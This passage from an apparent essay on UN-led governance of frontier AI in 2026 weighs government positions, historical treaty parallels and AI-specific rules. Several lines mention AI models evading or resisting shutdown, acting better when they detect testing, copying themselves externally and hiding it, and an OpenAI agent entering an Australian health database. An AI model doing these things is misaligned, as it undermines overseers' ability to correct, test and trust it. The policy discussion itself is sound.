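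A serious framework would change independent evaluation the most. Companies now largely decide who may examine an unreleased model and for how long, as OpenAI did with METR's investigators. A government that joined the framework would have to give outsiders access even when a company objected.

The next day Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed "common baselines for frontier AI systems", common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and matching safeguards. He wanted AI companies to be as accountable as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A baseline might require every developer to test whether a model can evade shutdown before releasing it. Guterres did not publicly suggest specific tests or a penalty for failing them.

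In the same speech, he asked for urgent negotiations on a "legally binding instrument" for autonomous weapons, but only a framework for frontier AI. He may have judged that a treaty on frontier AI had no chance. A framework could still become binding later, as happened with the 1992 climate convention, which set no enforceable emissions limits but led to stronger agreements.

By September 2026, Guterres was much more direct about AI than he had been in 2021. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that at a press conference that month he named "runaway artificial intelligence", the climate crisis and deepening inequality as three existential threats. He still used "existential" loosely, since inequality is very unlikely to end human life and he left out nuclear weapons and pandemics. But he also made the useful point that voluntary pauses in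 AI development would not solve the problem if nobody could verify them.

The deadline falls almost eleven months after Guterres leaves office, so it depends on a successor whom governments had not yet chosen when he spoke. The successor could pursue it at the next Global Dialogue in May 2027 and during a review of the Global Digital Compact in the Assembly session opening that September.

### Which governments want it

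Governments have not voted on Guterres's proposal. Most of the evidence about their views comes from a Security Council meeting on 23 September, two months before he made the proposal. The meeting was the Council's first specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

France, which called the meeting, wanted governments to write common rules within the UN and set up a global system for governing AI. The United Kingdom supported regulation, transparency from companies and better preparation for AI accidents. Russia agreed that people must stay in control of AI but argued that each state should decide how. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) reports all three positions. Russia's position would leave little room for the independent oversight that Guterres wants.

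The United States opposed the idea most clearly. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Trump administration had already rejected a global framework in June, when it urged countries with free-market economies to form partnerships and treat AI as an opportunity, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) considered the United States isolated in this position. That may be true in the General Assembly, but a framework without the United States would leave out many of the companies whose models it was meant to cover.

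China supports a larger role for the UN. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a widely accepted global framework and described the UN as the main channel for governing technology. In the November debate he also defended every country's right to use technology for peaceful purposes and criticised "technological barriers", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He was presumably referring in part to American limits on the export of advanced chips. China wanted technology companies to accept public oversight, but Fu does not seem to have offered access for foreign inspectors, which is harder to promise.

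Smaller countries often want protection as well as access. According to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026), Liberia argued that the Council should not wait for a collapse before organising a common defence, but also warned against over-regulation. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. Participants at the summit also wanted an international initiative to keep frontier AI under human control, Xinhua reported. According to President Emmanuel Macron, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had by then signed a separate French declaration, the Paris Call.

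The heads of two leading American companies asked the Council for more international cooperation than their government would accept. OpenAI's Sam Altman called for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and for fast incident reporting. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow bans that every country could support, such as one on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to be able to verify one another's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Companies may also have commercial reasons for this, since common rules would bind their competitors.

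The United States opposes global governance but still accepts some kinds of cooperation. After a summit in Washington in September, it agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree*). The two governments could use the channel in a crisis without accepting rules or inspectors, but the other 191 UN members have no part in it.

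### Is AI simply too new?

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the UN has had only four years to respond to the public concern that followed. Governments took longer to respond to the older dangers. The IAEA began work twelve years after the first atomic bombs, and governments opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature eleven years after that. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet, but governments did not agree on the climate convention until 1992. European governments held their first conference on controlling epidemics in 1851 and took 41 years to agree on a convention.

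By that standard, the UN is ahead of schedule on AI, having set up a scientific panel less than three years after ChatGPT's release. AI's newness is a good explanation for the lack of a treaty, but it is no reason to expect one soon, because time alone does not produce rules. A country needed years and a large industrial programme to build its first nuclear bomb, while OpenAI and Anthropic now release stronger models several times a year, so an AI treaty that took until 2045 could come too late to prevent the danger.

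### Do governments need a disaster first?

Disasters clearly helped in two of the three older cases, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a near miss, led Washington and Moscow to set up a direct communications link and agree to a partial ban on nuclear tests within a year. The SARS outbreak of 2003 led to a major revision of the health regulations, and COVID-19 led to the Pandemic Agreement.

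Climate change is the exception, because governments signed the 1992 convention mainly in response to forecasts, before most people could point to any damage. Governments can therefore sign a treaty without a disaster to prompt them. The influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions of people without producing a pandemic treaty, so a disaster is not always enough either.

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe, but the Hugging Face break-in was a warning. It gave the panel the subject of its first brief and was part of the background to the Council's September meeting. The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate that month mentioned AI, compared with five speeches four years earlier. The response has been faster than many governments' response to climate science, but it has consisted of meetings and statements. It probably lacks urgency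 partly because there has been no disaster. If governments wait for one, they may not get a second chance, because they could not negotiate with an AI system that had permanently escaped control as they can with defeated or exhausted states.

### Do experts disagree too much?

AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it could happen and which systems would cause it. Bengio, speaking as co-chair of the panel, said in July 2026 that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. At the Security Council, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, warned against science-fiction imagery and fear-based narratives. He thought the biggest risk was that only a few companies or countries would have powerful AI.

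Disagreement among experts delayed the first rules on epidemics. Delegates at the 1851 conference disagreed about whether cholera spread from person to person or came from foul air, and therefore about whether quarantine worked. Their successors adopted the first convention in 1892, after Robert Koch had identified the bacterium that causes the disease.

Governments agreed on the climate convention in 1992, before scientists were certain that humans had caused the warming observed so far. Two years earlier, the IPCC had said in its first report that this warming could be largely natural, and that detecting the human effect beyond doubt might take another decade or more. Scientists never disputed that nuclear weapons could destroy cities, and the nuclear treaty did not depend on settling whether smoke from a nuclear war would cause a long winter.

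Expert disagreement is therefore a weak explanation for having no AI rules at all, but a better one for the lack of precise limits. Climate scientists could at least agree on what to measure, such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. AI researchers have no comparable measure of how close a model is to escaping control, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

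### Do companies hold too much of the knowledge?

AI differs most clearly from the older dangers in how much governments and public institutions can learn about it without relying on companies. The American and Soviet governments built the first nuclear weapons themselves and kept the designs secret, so their negotiators could ask their own laboratories what was possible. Doctors and public health services usually notice new diseases. Oil companies did private research on global warming, but scientists at universities and public institutes could measure the atmosphere without them.

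Frontier AI developers know what an unreleased model can do, how it behaved in tests and whether anyone has copied it, but no government can easily observe this from outside. On the day of the September Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia had learned of the breach only months after it happened, according to The News International.

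The Pandemic Agreement's missing annex is a closer parallel. Drug companies own the factories and much of the knowledge needed to make vaccines, so governments must persuade them to take part. The annex has also been the hardest part of the agreement for governments to finish. International rules can still cover private companies, though. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants, with safeguards for business secrets. Chemical companies helped negotiators design those inspections.

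This explains the lack of verification well but the lack of binding rules less well, because a government can require companies by law to hand over information it does not yet have.

### Do many states care more about access?

Many governments worry more about being left without AI than about losing control of it. In November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on developing countries' access to AI. The resolution also opposes letting a few states or companies monopolise AI, and it excludes military uses. *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reported a vote of 79 to 57 with 42 abstentions and listed Western states among the opponents. The full Assembly was due to consider the resolution in December.

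Much of the Barbados summit on safety was also about access to AI. Its Bridgetown Call to Action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants proposed regional pools of advanced chips to give every country a basic amount of computing power.

Poorer countries had similar priorities in all three earlier negotiations. Many wanted nuclear power, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy. In the climate talks they wanted room for their economies to grow and money for cleaner technology. On pandemics they wanted vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines it couldn't afford.

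Demands for access slowed those negotiations and changed their results, but did not prevent agreement. They also gave rich countries something to offer. An AI agreement could follow the nuclear example by giving countries computing power and training if they accepted common safety tests. But wider access to nuclear power also spread some of the skills needed to make bombs. A copied AI model would spread faster than a reactor and would be much harder for inspectors to track.

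### The interests of the leading powers

These five explanations leave out one large difference between AI and nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it helped them keep other countries from getting weapons they both already had. Common baselines for frontier AI would instead apply first to companies in the leading countries, the United States and China.

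Washington also believes that it is ahead in AI, which gives it less reason to accept limits. US reluctance to accept limits has shaped climate policy too. American negotiators resisted binding emission limits in 1992, and in 2015 they needed an agreement that the president could join without Senate approval. Other governments accommodated them both times, and the resulting agreements had weak obligations. An AI framework that Washington would accept within a year would probably be voluntary.

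American opposition and companies' control of information about AI together explain more of the gap than AI's newness or disagreements among scientists. The first two could also change faster. A serious AI attack on American hospitals might persuade the US government that it needed to know what foreign laboratories were doing, and it could hardly demand inspections abroad while refusing them at home.

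### One system for every disaster, or separate rules for AI?

Some people who want the UN to do more about catastrophic risks favour the all-hazards approach that Guterres took in *Our Common Agenda*, while others want rules written specifically for AI.

The academics Luke Kemp and Catherine Rhodes gave early support to the first approach in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2020), which mapped international arrangements for eight hazards and two underlying drivers of risk. They found clusters of treaties and institutions on nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, and chemical and biological weapons, but doubted that many of them worked well. They found more gaps than effective policy for asteroids, supervolcanoes and catastrophic uses of AI. They recommended looking for instruments that could reduce several risks at once.

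Their map is out of date on AI because the field now has a panel, a forum and a place on the Security Council's agenda, but their judgement on binding international rules for catastrophic AI risk still holds six years later.

Part of the argument for shared arrangements is that these risks have common causes and similar effects. Distrust between great powers makes nuclear war more likely, discourages governments from reporting outbreaks and pushes AI companies to cut corners in a race. A severe pandemic, a nuclear war and an AI attack on power grids could all interrupt food supplies, so the same grain reserves and backup communications would help in each. Shared arrangements also make sense for a country that can afford only one emergency service.

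The UN already has an agreement of this type, the Sendai Framework, which governments adopted in 2015 to cover natural, technological and biological hazards. It is not binding and expires in 2030. Governments could add AI when they write its successor, which would be much easier than negotiating a new treaty. But the system is designed mainly to limit losses from disasters, and expertise in disaster response, such as evacuating a flooded city, does not qualify officials to evaluate AI models.

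Supporters of separate rules rely mainly on that objection. Biologists have to question a model and assess its answers to find out whether it could help someone design a pathogen, while engineers have to put it in situations where it could resist shutdown to find out whether it would. The IAEA can verify nuclear promises because its inspectors know how to measure uranium, and governments would not ask them to trace an influenza outbreak.

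*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from the Center on International Cooperation at New York University, proposes a common framework for testing frontier AI models. The scientific panel and national regulators would write it together. It would include shared categories of risk, basic transparency requirements and thresholds above which companies would have to disclose their findings.

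Experience from other fields can still help. Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN's AI panel, pointed out that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage dangerous systems through incident reports, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. She warned that these might not be enough for more capable AI agents. Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent may detect that it is being tested and behave better until the test ends.

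The case for separate rules is therefore much stronger for prevention than for response, where most of the work can be shared. But separate rules could leave gaps. If someone used an AI model to design a virus, WHO would handle the outbreak, diplomats working on biological weapons would discuss the crime, and an AI body would examine the model. Each could assume that another had checked the laboratory that made the virus. New bodies would also compete for money at a time when the UN is cutting its staff by a fifth.

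Kemp and Rhodes also suggested a "tail risk treaty", under which governments would agree in advance to act much more strongly if they saw early signs of a catastrophe. This might suit AI better than a general disaster agreement or a full treaty. It would require little of the United States at first, and experts would not have to settle how likely the danger is. Governments would only have to agree on what evidence would trigger stronger action, such as a test in which a model copied itself to outside computers and hid the fact.

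Guterres came close to this in September 2026 when he said governments needed to identify when more powerful systems might require stronger safeguards. But an agreement based on warning signs works only if someone can see them. Scientists anywhere can measure rising temperatures, whereas the warning signs from AI would usually appear first inside a company. Even this modest kind of treaty would therefore have to require companies to report test results and have someone outside the company check that the reports were true.
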